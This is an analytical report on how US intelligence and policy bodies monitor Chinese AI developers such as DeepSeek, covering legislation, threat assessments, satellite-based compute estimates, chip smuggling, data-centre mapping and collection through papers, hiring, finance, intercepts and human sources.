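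The plan is weak because it only makes recommendations. AGORA labels it "enacted", but Congress never voted on it, and the intelligence clause has no deadline, funding or lead agency, although many neighbouring items do name a lead. Five bodies share the task, so each could reasonably expect another to do it. A companion clause calls for the Pentagon and ODNI to keep updating their joint assessments of how widely American, rival and enemy security services have adopted AI tools. Those assessments are useful, but they could miss an excellent model that a country has built but its army hardly uses.

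Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said that monitoring foreign projects was critical because more warning would give US leaders more time to plan a response. His colleague Jenny Marron pointed out that the first three executive orders to follow the plan covered only the parts that promoted American AI. She doubted that agencies losing staff and money would carry out the security parts without a similar push.

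Congress usually passes AI legislation as part of the annual defence bill (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026). It did so again in December 2025, when the intelligence authorization act became law as a division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

Most of the act's AI provisions concern the agencies' own use of AI. One, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), covers chief AI officers, sharing AI systems between agencies and tracking how well those systems perform. The ban on DeepSeek may protect the agencies' data, but it doesn't help them learn about DeepSeek. The provisions most relevant to tracking foreign AI are a strategy for coordinating and sharing intelligence on emerging technologies and a mission manager for China. Congress also asked for a National Intelligence Estimate,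 the IC's most formal joint judgment, on Chinese advances in biotechnology. The act's list of contents includes no such estimate for AI, a surprising omission eleven months after R1.

The U.S. Senate's earlier version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also proposed a "China Economics and Intelligence cell" that would publish a report on Chinese economic power. The law has no section of that name.

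However, Congress could have ordered more work on Chinese AI in classified material outside the public text. The act comes with a secret spending schedule that has the force of law, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* also requires the executive branch to follow the directions in the two committees' reports.

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent its intelligence authorization bill for 2027 to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. The bill was still awaiting passage in August, when the committee published its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The most relevant provision the report describes would require the DNI to give the president and Congress an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence to export AI technology.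 To do that properly, analysts would have to estimate what a foreign buyer could build with the chips, and nobody had publicly made a similar estimate for DeepSeek. The analysis could also be a lot of work, depending on how many licences the requirement covered.

Other parts of the bill would extend the DeepSeek ban to many more Chinese companies and start a pilot program for sharing threat intelligence with American AI developers. The bill would also create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which is warning in Grabo's traditional sense. The committee proposed nothing equivalent for a sudden advance in Chinese AI.

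**The 2026 memorandum.** The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Trump directed the DNI to give priority to collection and analysis on foreign AI, from chips and data centres to models, applications and government policy. The memorandum covers threats to economic security and "strategic competitiveness" as well as to national security. The clearest change from 2024 is therefore that a company like DeepSeek could qualify as a priority on commercial grounds alone.

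Trump set no deadline for this work, although he gave officials 90 or 120 days for many other tasks in the same document. He promised a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain the details. He also told the secretary of state to develop a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) discusses the memorandum alongside an executive order from the same week that gave the NSA a role in reviewing American models before release.

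Directives like these bind the agencies, but a later president can cancel them, as Trump did with Biden's. They also cannot provide funding, which must come from Congress.

### Chinese AI in the annual threat assessments

ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment is the best regular public guide to what the agencies think. In the 2025 edition, the first after R1, ODNI wrote of a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" behind China's 2030 goal, according to Defense One. In 2026 ODNI focused less on China's ambition and more on its actual position and the economic effects that R1 had made hard to ignore. It described China as already driving the adoption of AI at scale, at home and abroad, and warned that other powers' progress was challenging American economic competitiveness.

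Neither description is specific. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate, she spent one sentence on Chinese AI. She named no Chinese AI company or model and did not estimate how far behind China was (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She was much more exact about other threats, telling senators that the number of missiles threatening the US homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and that North Korea had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

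So secrecy alone doesn't explain the vagueness about AI. ODNI is willing to publish numbers it trusts, even a forecast nine years ahead. It could in principle publish a range for the capability lag in months, though this would go out of date quickly and might move share prices. The lack of a published range could mean that the agencies had no agreed estimate, or that they kept one for classified briefings.

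Outside critics did not press the point. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) faulted the assessment for hedging on cyber operations and Taiwan but approved of how it treated AI, as something that makes other threats worse. That approach is reasonable in a report about threats.

### Proposals to reorganise the work

The Cipher Brief article contains the most developed plan for reform. It proposes turning ODNI's small Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The center would write its own analysis using every kind of source, plan collection and act as the IC's contact with technology companies. The main argument for it is that a single office would be responsible for the subject, so it would be clear whom to ask if Washington were surprised by another DeepSeek.

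The article also calls for regular net assessments, which compare two sides, whereas ordinary intelligence mostly describes the foreign one. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the IC's joint long-range judgments, would report each year on the technologies most likely to matter, drawing on experts in American and allied companies. It would brief Congress and the public, and the agencies would then use the results to reset their collection priorities. The CIA, the NSA, the NGA and the Treasury and Commerce departments would put more resources into tracking foreign technology and economics, especially China's.

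Both ideas would need closer contact with American companies, because an analyst cannot judge how far DeepSeek is behind OpenAI without knowing how advanced OpenAI is. The Cipher Brief says intelligence experts face heavy bureaucratic hurdles before approaching people in US industry, and calls for looser rules.

Funding is one difficulty. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2026, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51*, and the same amount for 2027, which is a cut after inflation. The account that pays for much of ODNI's coordinating work is shrinking faster. Congress authorised $678.9 million for it in 2026, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would authorise $568 million, about 16% less, not counting any classified additions.

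The Senate committee also wants a smaller ODNI. Its bill would abolish the IC's innovation unit, its chief data officer and its Foreign Languages Program. Cutting the language program is odd if the aim is to follow Chinese companies that publish in Chinese, although agencies could still train their own linguists. The 2026 act had called for a plan to "optimize" ODNI's staffing. Adding a new centre to ODNI would go against these plans.

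Duplication is a more serious objection to a new centre, because more money would not solve it. The CIA already has a science directorate and links to In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology useful to intelligence. The Energy Department and CAISI also have technical experts. A new centre might take scarce specialists from these organisations and add another layer of coordination above them. Grabo also observed that a few well-placed analysts often do better than a large group, which is another argument against a new centre.

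The net assessment is easier to defend. A small team could write one, and if it included a dated public judgment about the capability lag, Congress could check a year later whether the agencies had been right. The 2027 bill already contains another modest proposal, to send IC employees to work temporarily at technology companies and bring the experience back. It would not produce many experts quickly, but it would produce some without a new institution.

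### Evidence that agencies have acted

The clearest public result so far is CAISI's testing of Chinese models, which the Action Plan called for. There is much less evidence about the intelligence agencies themselves.

AI's greater prominence in the 2026 threat assessment suggests attention to the subject, but ODNI could have written those passages without collecting anything new. Ellis said in an interview that the CIA was looking broadly at possible routes to more powerful AI. He spoke a week after the Action Plan came out, too early for his comments to reflect any effect of the plan.

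There is also no public evidence that officials finished the review of priorities that Biden ordered. His memorandum also required ODNI to report on the IC's progress by 21 July 2025, with contributions from the CIA, the NSA, the DIA and the NGA, but the report was to go to the president. The Federation of American Scientists still lists the January 2021 directive as the current rules for the NIPF. This shows that the procedure has not changed, but the priorities may have, because the DNI can move Chinese AI up the matrix without rewriting the directive.

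ODNI uses a central library of finished intelligence to track how well the agencies respond to each priority, and the DNI reports on this to the president every year. Members of the intelligence committees could ask how many reports on Chinese AI developers the agencies produced in 2024 and how many in 2026. The comparison would show whether the instructions had changed what analysts spend their time on, though not whether the reports were any good.

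## Estimating a foreign developer's computing power from outside

An analyst studying a Chinese AI developer can begin with the equipment that cools its chips. The analyst estimates electrical power from the cooling equipment, the number of chips from the power, and the possible training compute from the number of chips. Each step requires an assumption, and the errors in those assumptions multiply.

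### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI, the research group that checked DeepSeek's cost figures, makes such estimates publicly for data centres around the world. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling units are the most useful because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch's researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on the number and size of its fans. They then calculate

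power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects its estimate of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The method does not work at all for some designs, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

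It is harder to tell which chips are inside. Unless the owner discloses them, Epoch's researchers infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time, which is difficult if it buys secretly.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. A satellite image from June 2025 showed coloured streaks on some of the cooling fans. Moving blades leave these streaks because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so Epoch AI concluded that the first building was running. Later clues included cars parked outside and water vapour above the towers. By August 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 170 MW of computing power, with the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone watching from the start would have had about 20 months' notice of the first building.

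Epoch's researchers believe the chips are Huawei's own Ascend models, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's. If they had assumed Nvidia H100s at a typical 1.4 kilowatts each, they would have estimated about 121,000 chips, 50% more than they did. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Horinger's computing capacity at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger has about 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives as 946 MW, so comparing power alone would make Horinger's computing capacity look more than twice as large as it is.

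### From chips to training compute

Suppose images of a foreign site suggest a total power supply of 100 MW, with 80 MW for computing, and the analyst has reason to believe the chips are H100s or similar. An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, or about 1.4 kW including its share of the server and network. Dividing 80,000 kW by 1.4 kW per chip gives about 57,000 chips.

Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

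57,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the power estimate could be off by Epoch's factor of 1.4, the site might hold between 41,000 and 80,000 chips. If those chips run at 30% to 50% of full speed, the whole training run would use between about 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 90-day length is also a guess, because pictures can show that a site is busy but not whether it is training one model, training dozens, or answering users' questions.

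DeepSeek-V3 was a much smaller training run. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, for about 57 days. A standard rule is that training takes about six operations per parameter in use per token (a fragment of text). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). This implies that the chips ran at about a third of their full speed.

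| | Hypothetical site | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 57,000 | 2,048 | 512 |
| Power for computing | 80 MW | 2.9 MW | 0.7 MW |
| Length of run | 90 days | 57 days | 8 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 10²³ at most |

The figure for R1-Zero assumes that its chips worked as efficiently as V3's. They were probably less efficient, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers.

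A cluster that draws 3 MW fits in one room of an ordinary commercial data centre. China had 633 large and hyperscale data centres in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), and any of them could have housed V3's chips without a change to its roof that an analyst would notice. DeepSeek could have trained R1 in the same room on a quarter of those chips, so even a perfect picture of the building would have shown nothing new. In principle, the hypothetical site could have done all of V3's training in about two days and all of R1's in under three hours.

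### Heat, electricity, customs records and tenders

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to check whether a country is complying with a future AI agreement. A state could use five of them without the other side's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These five are also useful to an intelligence agency when there is no agreement.

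The review argues that infrared images are promising because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. They could help assess a building that has no visible fans. The main risk is a false alarm, because factories and data centres that only store files are hot too. An operator can also hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water.

Unlike a site's cooling equipment, its electricity data can show how much the site is used. An agency might get the data by spying on the grid or by placing its own measuring devices. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements may reveal only large sites, and that an operator could put a data centre inside a power plant. A site's total consumption also doesn't show how much of it goes to AI. National totals are too large to reveal a single developer's use. China's data centres used 22.9 billion kilowatt-hours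 in the first quarter of 2026, according to China Electricity Council figures cited in Blockport's *China maps 319,972 solar sites and 91,609 turbines with AI*. V3's chips would have used about 4 million kilowatt-hours in their entire training run, less than one five-thousandth of that.

Customs records can reveal a sudden rise in imports of advanced chips. Their main weakness is that the declared goods or destination may be false. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* describes smugglers who doctor export papers, mislabel goods and route them through several countries and front companies. It also reports that Singapore, which has few users of such chips, had come to account for nearly 18% of Nvidia's sales. But according to Nvidia's filings, chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 2% of its revenue. Most of those sales therefore went elsewhere, to legitimate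 buyers or otherwise, and neither figure shows how many chips reached China.

Chinese tenders and purchase notices sometimes list the exact chip. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, examined 26 procurement and corporate records for Reuters. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 for about $123,000. In January its cybersecurity school had rented two servers with eight H200s each for fine-tuning models and reinforcement learning. Satellite images could not have revealed a job that small or its purpose.

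The notices understate the total, though, because they cover universities and other public bodies, which must publish them, while a private company like DeepSeek can buy without announcing it. Baptista found little in them about where the chips had come from or where the rented servers were. Plans can overstate the total, because a company may not get the chips it plans to install. Quartz reported that Chinese firms intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the western deserts.

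### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chips that arrived illegally are the largest gap in any count of China's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the median estimate for these chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's researchers reached this estimate in two ways. First, they added up the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close. But the first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers assumed 25%, based partly on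 detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. CNAS (2025) cautioned that this was an extrapolation from known cases, not a total of confirmed ones. Both estimates are useful evidence that smuggling is large, but neither provides much information about any one developer.

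Even a physical count of chips may be inconclusive. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

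Investigators can also estimate how much power a known number of chips would need. A firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 MW in a country whose data centres have only a few hundred in total. That is a good reason to doubt that all the servers stayed in Thailand. In November 2026, Bloomberg traced one rack of restricted Nvidia GB300 chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte to a data centre in China, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). This is much stronger evidence than a statistical model, but it does not show how many other racks there are.

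### What officials said about DeepSeek's chips

In April 2025 the House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek appeared to use Nvidia chips and "reportedly" had tens of thousands that the United States had by then restricted. The committee took its figures from SemiAnalysis, which listed 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100, and 30,000 H20s.

The word "currently" matters because the export rules changed over time. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, bought its A100s in 2021, before the controls. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. The H100s, a sixth of the total, were the only type that had never been legal to sell there.

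The committee also cited arrests in Singapore, which it linked directly to the illegal export of chips to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a June 2025 Reuters report carried by NDTV, makes the weaker claim that Singapore charged three men with fraud and that local media had connected the case to DeepSeek. The committee published no shipping record, invoice or serial number for a restricted chip in DeepSeek's possession.

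In the same Reuters report, a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s. The official said DeepSeek had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was trying to get remote access to American chips in data centres there. The official would not say whether it had succeeded and gave no details of the shell companies. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed. Reuters could not verify any number.

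Nvidia replied that its own review showed DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek did not respond. The accounts may be partly compatible, because DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on H800s, as it reported, while also owning some H100s. If so, the official's claim would matter more for estimating what DeepSeek could do next than for explaining how it built R1.

Later claims concerned Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* relays an account from The Information, a technology news site. Dealers had allegedly taken servers apart abroad, moved the parts through customs under false pretences and reassembled the servers in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" but would follow up any report.

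In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Arab News. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips before releasing the model, but declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond.

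The public case that DeepSeek holds smuggled chips depends almost entirely on anonymous officials and other unnamed sources. The claim is plausible, given how much smuggling there appears to be, but outsiders can't check it or tell whether DeepSeek has a few hundred such chips or tens of thousands. Intelligence agencies may have good evidence for it and good reasons to keep that evidence secret.

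### Mapping China's data centres

Public maps of Chinese data centres have improved much since R1. In June 2025 Strider, a strategic intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, published a survey of 207 Chinese AI data centres. According to The Washington Times (2025), it gave their addresses, operating status, computing capacity and main stakeholders. One of them is about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan, and the survey found it running assistants built on DeepSeek's models. It shows that data centres can use the sea to carry away heat, one of the hiding methods in the review by Wasil and colleagues.

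SemiAnalysis has mapped far more, but its count includes data centres of every kind. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24,000 MW. It found that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, partly because several large owners have never been listed on a stock exchange and most sources are in Chinese. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed model instead of publishing it, as FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes, so few outsiders can check the total.

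Epoch's open database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, but only three of its 86 sites are Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reports these figures, attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

Visits can fill some of the gaps. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis staff toured a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, planned for up to 800 MW. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) reports that builders had finished the first 120 MW within a year. The cooling system has no central chillers, so an analyst who looked for them might misjudge its capacity. A local report counted 22 data centre projects in the surrounding zone. With so much construction in one region, an outsider could not identify the right building from the claim that DeepSeek's Blackwells were "in Inner Mongolia".

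### Finding a data centre that someone wants to hide

Epoch AI acknowledges that open-source researchers can miss sites smaller than about 100 MW. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept communications, so they can probably find smaller sites, though none has published the smallest size it can detect.

A developer could train a large model with less than 100 MW. Under the assumptions used for the hypothetical site, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips and 45 MW for computing. Over a year, the same run would need about 8,000 chips and 11 MW. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at around 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much. A developer could also spread the work over several small sites, though less efficiently.

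Combining methods, so that one catches what another misses, works well for detecting very large projects. A company trying to match the biggest American sites, which now draw around 1,000 MW, would need land, substations and an enormous number of chips, and several of these would probably reveal the project. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the largest projects are becoming easier to spot.

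Nearly all of these methods could miss computing power that a developer rents abroad. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. These chips never pass through Chinese customs, don't use Chinese electricity and don't appear in images of China. An analyst might easily find the building and still not know who its customers were. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives remote access and smuggling as the main reasons its estimate is reliable only to within a factor of ten. Grunewald thinks the two together probably account for almost half of China's AI computing power.

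The best evidence about rented chips is in the rental companies' records, which a government could obtain through law or diplomacy. The review also considers inspections, which need the other country's consent, and chips that report their own location. Nvidia is developing a location feature for Blackwell and later chips, and the House committee wanted to make location checks a condition of some export licences. These checks could make smuggling riskier, but they would not cover Huawei's chips or the older Nvidia chips already in China.

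More efficient training also makes the method less reliable. V3 beat Meta's Llama 3 70B with about half the computing power. So even an analyst who knew exactly how many chips DeepSeek was using, and judged from Meta's results what they could produce, would have expected a much weaker model.

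## Learning a developer's methods and plans from papers, people, money and communications

An analyst who had counted every chip DeepSeek owned would still have needed to know how the company had learned to use them. Researchers can develop a new training method on very little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. Researchers with only eight H100 chips could have developed half of them. Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about 11 kW, too little for any satellite to pick out. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

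Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a developer has to test the promising ones at scale. Barnett also found that the requirements of the more resource-intensive innovations doubled each year. His catalogue leaves out reinforcement learning, where R1's main advance lay, but R1-Zero needed only 512 chips for about eight days. An outsider would have had to look for that advance in documents, conversations and what people knew.

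### Papers, code and the Chinese-language press

A technical paper can disclose a method completely, and anyone can read it on the day it appears, but the developer decides how long after the experiment to publish it. DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning algorithm nearly a year before R1. Code is more exact than a paper because an engineer can run it, though a company may publish only the parts it wants outsiders to use.

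Much published material goes unread because there is so much of it and it is in Chinese. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found almost no data-driven work by American or European observers on China's progress towards general AI, and especially little that used Chinese-language sources. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues built a pilot "watchboard", a database of Chinese researchers, institutions and projects that analysts could monitor for signs of coming events, much like Grabo's list of indicators. They wrote that the United States had no such board for science and technology.

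The first version of the watchboard covered about 30 organisations, which the team chose for their professional status, accomplishments and published research. A hedge fund's AI staff would have had trouble meeting those criteria in 2022. Hannas and colleagues admitted that they might have missed "some transformative development happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight". DeepSeek came close to fitting both descriptions, since it started in a provincial capital in 2023 and published in English.

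The Chinese press is a better guide to the state than to a private laboratory. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Victor (2024) points out that Chinese media coverage closely reflects what the Communist Party wants because the Party controls the media. This helps analysts who follow AI policy, but the two long interviews with Liang Wenfeng were far more useful for learning DeepSeek's research plans.

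### Telling an advance from a boast

Parameter counts are a poor guide to a model's capability and are easy to inflate, especially in mixture-of-experts models. Ranking Chinese companies by these counts would mostly have shown an analyst which companies were most eager to announce them. In June 2021 Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters and what it called "nascent cognitive and creative abilities". Five months later it announced one with 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 is far more capable than either, with only 671 billion.

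Arithmetic like Epoch AI's check of V3's chip-hours can expose some false claims, but finding out whether a method works requires trying it. For R1, that could mean training an open base model on a few thousand mathematics problems with known answers, using the published reward rule. If the model's accuracy rises roughly as the paper describes, the method probably works. The test requires some chips and, more importantly, people who have trained models before and can tell a bad method from their own mistake. AI agents can now write much of the code, but someone still has to decide which claims are worth testing.

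Analysts can also misjudge where a genuine result came from. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent this is right, a strong Chinese model is better evidence that its developer can follow quickly than that it could lead. The committee's report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot weigh all the evidence. Some of the best evidence is probably in the American companies' records of who sent requests to their models and what those requests were.

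### Hiring and researchers' movements

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for an agency to follow many of them by name. Job advertisements can reveal a company's plans months before a model exists. A company that suddenly advertises for reinforcement learning engineers probably plans to do more reinforcement learning. An agency can also notice when several specialists join the same employer, or when a productive author stops publishing.

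None of these signs is very specific. After o1, any serious AI company had reason to want reinforcement learning engineers, and researchers stop publishing for many reasons. Many of DeepSeek's staff were new graduates with little record to follow. A move between rival companies is more informative because people take methods with them, but an outsider learns only that knowledge could have moved.

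### Investment and purchases

When a developer has to raise money, an analyst may learn of its plans before it spends anything. High-Flyer paid for everything at DeepSeek, so there was no funding round to watch. Training R1 didn't require an unusual payment either, since the company already had the chips. Someone with full access to DeepSeek's bank accounts in late 2024 would probably have seen salaries and electricity bills, but nothing that pointed to R1.

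Financial intelligence is better at finding large hardware purchases and long rentals. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI equipment, as they already report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. In their main example, a bank's report in the early 2010s led authorities to discover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. But a buyer can hide behind shell companies, and a Chinese bank has little reason to help Washington.

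A developer's purchases can reveal more than the amount it spends. The House committee found that American firms were helping to supply data used to train Chinese models. A supplier who receives an order for thousands of hard problems with checked answers has a good clue about the customer's next training run.

### Intercepted communications

An agency that intercepts the right message could learn of a successful training run the same day. It might also learn about failures, which companies rarely publish. Scher thinks states could use signals intelligence to monitor known developers and look for unknown ones.

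Public evidence of agencies spying on companies' communications is old or indirect. In 2014, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. For AI companies there are only hints. For example, anonymous officials described DeepSeek's chips without explaining how they knew, and their information could have come from intercepts, chip dealers or informants.

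Colleagues in one office can talk in person, and an agency may be unable to read encrypted messages. It may also overlook an important message that it can read. A linguist who knew nothing about AI would have no reason to pass on a line about a reward curve that had finally stopped collapsing, even though it might be the most important intercept of the month. Better security will make communications harder to use as a source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, notes that stronger protection for AI models may come at the expense of cyber intelligence.

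Some traffic may reach American companies without interception. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September 2026 Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to the American model Claude. Such queries might show how a company collects training data, but probably not what its researchers have discovered.

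### Human sources

A person inside a company can explain what the documents leave out, such as which experiments failed and what the founder wants to do next. An existing source could report a breakthrough within days, though recruiting a new one usually takes much longer.

According to press reports, the CIA had increased its collection on Chinese AI companies by 2023. Victor reports that William Burns, then the agency's director, said in 2024 that it had more than doubled its budget for work on China. Neither account shows whether the CIA had a source at DeepSeek or any other AI company, and that information is classified.

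*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) is about what case officers, who recruit and handle agents, should do, and contains few claims about what they do now. Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, thinks the system for telling officers what to collect is too reactive. Headquarters can send an officer a question about an obscure technology, but an officer who happens to hear something valuable that nobody has asked about may not recognise its value. He wants every officer to have basic training in AI, with headquarters supplying deeper expertise. That seems about right for a case like R1, because an officer didn't need to understand the algorithm to report that a small company in Hangzhou thought it could match o1.

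Mulligan also expects more fabrication. A source with no real information can use a language model to invent plausible technical reports, and can run it on a private computer so that nobody else sees the prompts. Officers who cannot judge such material are easy to fool, so the same specialists who test companies' claims need to check it. Cameras and automated analysis of people's movements are also making it more dangerous for officers and agents to meet, and an agent who is caught can expect prison or worse. But some AI researchers are uneasy about their own work, and Mulligan thinks officers could appeal to that unease.

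### China's shrinking openness

In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an archive of thousands of Chinese academic journals, theses and conference papers. Victor reports that some access returned in 2024, but not to certain journals on national security. China also limited foreign access to Wind, a database of company registrations that could help an analyst identify a developer's owners. Ministries published 68% of their top-level policy documents in 2022, down from 88% in 2015, and the government withheld its new five-year plan for science and innovation.

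Personal contact has also declined. Chinese academics have needed their universities' approval for foreign trips since 2016, and in 2020 universities began applying the rule to online events. About 700 American students went to China in 2023, down from 15,000 a year in the early 2010s, so fewer future analysts will know the country firsthand.

In 2026 China extended travel controls to private AI companies. InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg, reports that the government had restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early in the year. The government had grown more worried after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later made Meta undo. Rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop anyone they judge a danger to industrial or technological security from leaving the country,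 according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

Reports emerged later that month that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) stresses in *怕都跑去美國？* that this is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government knows how many families it covers. Sources cited by 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* say the list will probably grow. The controls mean fewer conversations at foreign conferences, where meeting a Chinese researcher is cheap and legal. Bloomberg suggested that they may also push ambitious people to leave early in their careers. People who leave early could talk more freely but would know less.

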